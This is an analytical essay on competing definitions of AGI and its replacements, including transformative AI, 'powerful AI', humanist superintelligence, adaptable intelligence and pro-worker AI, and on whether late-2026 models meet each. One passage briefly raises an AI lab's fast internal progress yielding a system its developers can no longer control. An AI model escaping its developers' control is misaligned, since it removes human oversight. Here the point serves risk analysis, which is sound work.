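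Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their model by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities affect whether the loop sustains itself. If data on other kinds of work were scarce, the loop could accelerate without speeding up broad capabilities or economic growth. They expect any such acceleration to spread to other tasks with easily checked answers, including much of mathematics and programming, but progress would be very uneven across tasks.

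This is a problem for people who defend AGI as the name of the decisive threshold. A system that sets off an intelligence explosion might fail Hendrycks and colleagues' test because it lacks long-term memory, or fail OpenAI's Charter definition because it cannot do most economically valuable work. Someone waiting for a system to meet either definition could miss the start of the explosion. Defenders could reply that the hardest parts of research, such as choosing problems and working with colleagues, need broad ability, so only something close to AGI could fully automate it. The importance of automating the last human tasks gives this reply some support. They could also say that an explosion started by a narrow system would soon produce a general one. AGI would then be a result of the break rather than its cause, but it would still be what changed most people's lives.

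Automating AI research is also a difficult case for people who dismiss thresholds. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument relies on technology spreading slowly through other people's organizations, but an AI company that automates its own research can start using a better model as soon as it is ready, without waiting for a hospital to approve it or a factory to change its layout. Kapoor and Narayanan could still be right that the effects would spread slowly elsewhere. But fast progress inside a laboratory could matter before any effects spread, for example if it produced a system that its developers could no longer control.

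Critics who would rather talk about competition for digital work can fairly say that their description covers AI research too. But their usual evidence would miss the automation of AI research, because the jobs are too few to show up in payroll data and a laboratory might keep hiring until shortly before it stopped needing people. More useful evidence would be the share of research that AI does unaided, the number of experiments waiting for chips, and how quickly efficiency is improving. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures, most of which only the companies have.

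## Other ways to name the goal

An AI system could automate AI research and still fall short of most definitions of AGI, so some people want a better name. Several executives also dislike the term. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* reports that Dario Amodei had "always disliked" it, that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called it "outdated", and that Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, described it as marketing "hypnosis". Gizmodo suspected the industry of backing away from a promise it lacked the technology to keep. That explanation has looked weaker since September, when OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

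### Transformative AI

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant the term to be less restrictive than AGI, so a system that greatly accelerated science would count even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities.

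The comparison leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. An AI system needs to meet only one of its three conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, in 2016, without help and at about the cost of human labor.
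- It is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and is itself the main cause of such a change.

The second condition fixes a problem with OpenAI's Charter, which does not specify which year's economy to use.

The term still caused confusion. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that nobody had explained what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, admitted that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

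"Transformative AI" has also acquired several meanings, as "AGI" did. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often take it to mean a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, from 3 percent a year to 30, for example, or the automation of a substantial part of cognitive labor. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) requires machines that could do every economically valuable task better than people. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, offer Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" as one description. An AI that revolutionized medicine and did nothing else could meet Karnofsky's definition but probably none of the others.

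The name directs attention to consequences, including those of a narrow system, but leaves out who benefits. AI can transform an economy while most people gain little, and *Redistributive Policies* predicts that a small group, such as the owners of AI companies and data centers, will capture most of the gains unless governments intervene.

### The companies' names

According to Public Knowledge Project's *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than the best people in most fields, works by itself for long periods, uses digital tools, coordinates many copies of itself and runs much faster than a person. Agrawal and colleagues describe millions of such systems, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. Most definitions of AGI compare one machine with one person, so they leave out the effect of having many fast copies. Amodei uses the idea to warn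 of what may be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports. But "powerful AI" is such an ordinary phrase that few people would guess it has a special meaning, and it doesn't suggest that office workers might be the first to notice such systems.

"Humanist superintelligence" describes how Microsoft says it will behave. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) rejects the idea of a race to AGI and promises systems that will "support and grow human roles, not take them away". In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he says Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) nonetheless interpreted the new team as an attempt to catch up in the AGI race.

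Unlike "AGI", the name makes human control part of the goal. But Suleyman's main example is a diagnostic system that solved 85 percent of a medical journal's difficult cases, while doctors solved about 20 percent at best. Whether that system supports doctors or replaces them depends on how hospitals use it, and his definition includes no test to distinguish the two.

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, the letter that introduced the term, Mark Zuckerberg raises the question of who will control the technology. He expects people to own assistants that run on devices such as glasses, and to spend less time on productivity software and more on creating things and seeing friends. He does not explain how they would pay for this if their employers also had superintelligence, since an assistant can make people more capable without making anyone willing to hire them.

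The companies' safety frameworks are more specific. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a dangerous area, such as hacking, at which the company restricts a model or adds safeguards. Engineers can test for a particular danger without agreeing on what intelligence is. But these thresholds leave out most effects on jobs, and separate tests could miss a danger that comes from a combination of moderate abilities.

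### Adaptability instead of generality

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects to the word "general". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that evolution made people specialists in surviving, and that we feel general only because we cannot see our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, yet programmers can easily write software that beats him.

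One proposed alternative is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI, meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. Its proponents would measure it by how fast it learns. They think specialized systems will beat general ones, so that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry, for example. This is partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem.

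Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with realistic limits on time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right about that, but hardly any customer wants a machine that solves every possible problem. The tasks people pay for have a lot in common, which is why one model can write insurance reports and design logos. SAI would have to beat people at everything they do, so it is at least as broad as AGI in the everyday sense.

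Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's Charter definition partly because testing it would require an endless list of tasks. Their own measure has a similar problem, since someone must choose which new tasks a system should learn. They also leave "utility" undefined, which makes it unclear which tasks beyond human ability would count. Still, they draw attention to learning, which tests of finished work largely fail to measure.

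### Pro-worker AI

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) start from what they want AI to do for workers. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Of the five types of technology they describe, only one is clearly pro-worker.

| Type of technology | Example | Pro-worker? |
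|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their current tasks | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Ambiguous |
| Makes existing machines better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Ambiguous |
| Automates tasks | A robot that installs cables | No |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A blood oximeter | Ambiguous |
| Creates new tasks for people | Fiber optics, which need specialist installers | Yes |

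They illustrate the choice with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first guides anyone who can use a screwdriver through an inspection, so airlines no longer need to pay for expertise. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults but also lets novices compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to repair spacecraft, work that few people do yet. One AI model could plausibly run all three, so knowing whether that model was AGI would not tell a mechanic which tool the airline had bought.

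Acemoglu and colleagues blame the shortage of pro-worker tools partly on incentives. Managers may prefer automation because it weakens workers' bargaining power, even when another tool would produce more. They also blame an "ideological vision" in computer science that treats AGI as the highest goal. A company that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to pay for tools for workers it may soon no longer need. This account of how the goal could affect investment is more specific than most, but they present it as a suspicion and rely on anecdotal evidence about what companies are building.

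In a critique of the paper, the economist Joshua Gans finds a paradox in their definition. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people the same abilities can make those abilities worth less. Universal education made literacy worth less to the people who could already read, but nobody calls it anti-worker. Gans also argues that people cannot reliably predict a tool's effects. Acemoglu and colleagues partly concede this. They call an AI assistant for cleaners potentially pro-worker and say Amazon's app for managing delivery drivers is not, though they guess that the two use much the same technology.

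Their case for collaboration also depends on AI being unreliable. They say an automation tool must be nearly flawless to be useful, but that a collaborator can be useful despite making mistakes. However, an AI that fails 40 percent of the time can still be cheaper than a person if someone can check its work quickly. "Pro-worker AI" is therefore a reasonable aim for public spending and product design, but it is a poor description of what the leading companies are building and has little to do with hacking or loss of control.

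### Do today's best models qualify?

The strongest public models of late 2026 include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The table shows how six definitions apply to them, based on the test results and economic data available so far.

| Definition | Do they qualify? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive: equals a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | Probably not | One weak ability is enough to fail, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in 2025 |
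| Economic: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No | Fable 5.2 fails nearly 60 percent of freelance projects, and the definition also includes physical work |
| Graded: at least as good as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks ("Competent AGI") | Arguably | Models match or beat professionals on many well-specified tasks but are much weaker on others |
| Transformative AI, by Karnofsky's detailed definition | No | They cannot do half of the world's paid work, or all of a scientist's, without help |
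| Self-sufficient AI population | No | AI still depends on people for power, chips and repairs, perhaps tens of millions of them |
| Obsoleting Machine | No | They complete tasks but cannot yet take over most jobs from end to end |

Competent AGI has arguably arrived, depending on which tasks count. GPT-5.2 Pro, an older model, won or tied 74 percent of its comparisons with experienced professionals, which suggests that it was better than the typical professional at those tasks. The definition also requires the ability to learn new skills, and GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games efficiently. The freelance results are evidence against this level having been reached. Morris and colleagues never listed the tasks, so people could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether Competent AGI has arrived.

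A company that used the Competent AGI definition could reasonably argue that it had built AGI even if its models clearly fell short of the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

Some of these verdicts could change much sooner than others. A new model with good long-term memory might remove the main obstacle to meeting the cognitive definition, but no software release would give AI its own mines and chip factories. The verdict under Karnofsky's simpler definition might even change in retrospect. If the models of 2026 turn out to have set off an economic revolution, historians could reasonably say that transformative AI already existed in 2026.

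### What a usable definition needs

Aguilera Briones asks what a definition needs for independent judges to agree on whether a system meets it. He scores definitions as high, partial or low on five criteria.

| Criterion | Cognitive | Economic | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can independent people run the test and get the same result? | High | Partial | Partial |
| Does it require breadth, across fields chosen in advance? | High | Partial | High |
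| Is it explicit about whether a system must act by itself? | Partial | Partial | High |
| Is the standard of comparison precise? | High | Partial | Partial |
| Does it keep its meaning over time? | Partial | Partial | Partial |

No definition fully meets all five criteria. The cognitive definition and Chollet's skill-learning definition come closest, with the same marks. The Charter wording gets no high marks.

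Aguilera Briones did not score the replacement names, but the same questions separate them fairly well. Karnofsky's detailed definition is the most precise because it specifies a year, a share of wages, a cost and the absence of human help, but it is deliberately narrow and so fails on breadth. "Powerful AI" is explicit about autonomy and uses Nobel Prize winners as its standard, but has no agreed test. SAI has a measure but no list of tasks, and does not specify which humans a system must exceed. Microsoft's and Meta's names fail the first criterion because no result would show that either company had failed to build what it promised. Researchers could test whether a tool was pro-worker by tracking wages and hiring, but only after employers had adopted it.

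His sixth criterion, which has no score, is about power. He asks who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal and who may change the rules. He also applies these questions to the companies' safety thresholds. OpenAI's own leaders make the final decision, with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic also certifies its own models, but it publishes risk reports and a log of changes, and says it wants independent outside review. The 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft went further by assigning verification of AGI to outside experts, though the public could not appeal. A precise definition can therefore still be a bad basis for law if the company it applies to decides when it has been met.

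### One name or several

Aguilera Briones also distinguishes four possible uses for a definition of AGI. People who only need a shared vocabulary can use a vague definition. Forecasters need one tied to a measurable trend. A rule for triggering precautions should trigger them early, even if this causes some false alarms. A contract or law that depends on a yes-or-no verdict needs a test that both sides will accept.

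People need a definition of the goal for different purposes, and these needs conflict. Suppose a government used one AGI threshold both to restrict dangerous models and to start payments to displaced workers. If it set the threshold at the ability to do most jobs, it would not have restricted GPT-6 Astra, which reached OpenAI's critical level for hacking but failed about four in five freelance projects. If it used hacking ability instead, it would have started the payments when unemployment was only about 4 percent. Investors need other information, such as what customers will pay and what the computing costs. Researchers may do better with several goals, since a single one can draw money away from promising alternatives.

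This is a strong argument for separate tests, but the best argument for a shared word is political. Voters will not follow a dozen thresholds in company documents, and a company that can choose among many goals can always announce that it has met one. A single word lets people ask whether a candidate supports building the technology at all. It can also cover a combination of abilities that separate tests would miss.

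Shared definitions help smaller countries too. Aguilera Briones notes that nineteen Latin American countries produce about 6.6 percent of the world's output but receive 1.12 percent of its AI investment. Few could afford to write and maintain their own standards. A common standard would let them compare results and rely on audits done elsewhere. He adds that they need enough expertise to challenge a foreign definition and refuse changes to it. Otherwise a company or government abroad could redefine a term for them, as the White House did for its own agencies when it applied "Super Intelligence" to all AI.

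A term doesn't need a single threshold to be understood. Countries set different ages for driving, voting and buying alcohol, yet people know what "adult" means. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act works partly this way. Voters can support or oppose the single idea in its title, while its pause on advanced AI has a separate threshold based on training computation. The permanent ban has no numerical threshold, so officials or judges would have to decide when it applied to a machine.
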